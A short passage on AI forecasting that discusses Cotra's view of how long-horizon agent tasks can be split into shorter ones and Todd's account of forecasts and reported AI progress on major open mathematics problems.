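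People could disagree about what a 100-hour time horizon means even if it was forecast correctly. Cotra points out that a month-long software project is often a collection of shorter tasks. If managers could always divide projects this way, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

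Forecasts of when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics appear to have been much worse than forecasts for benchmarks. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve such a problem, for example one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a breakthrough by December 2027 at 7%, partly from underestimating FrontierMath and partly from expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries.
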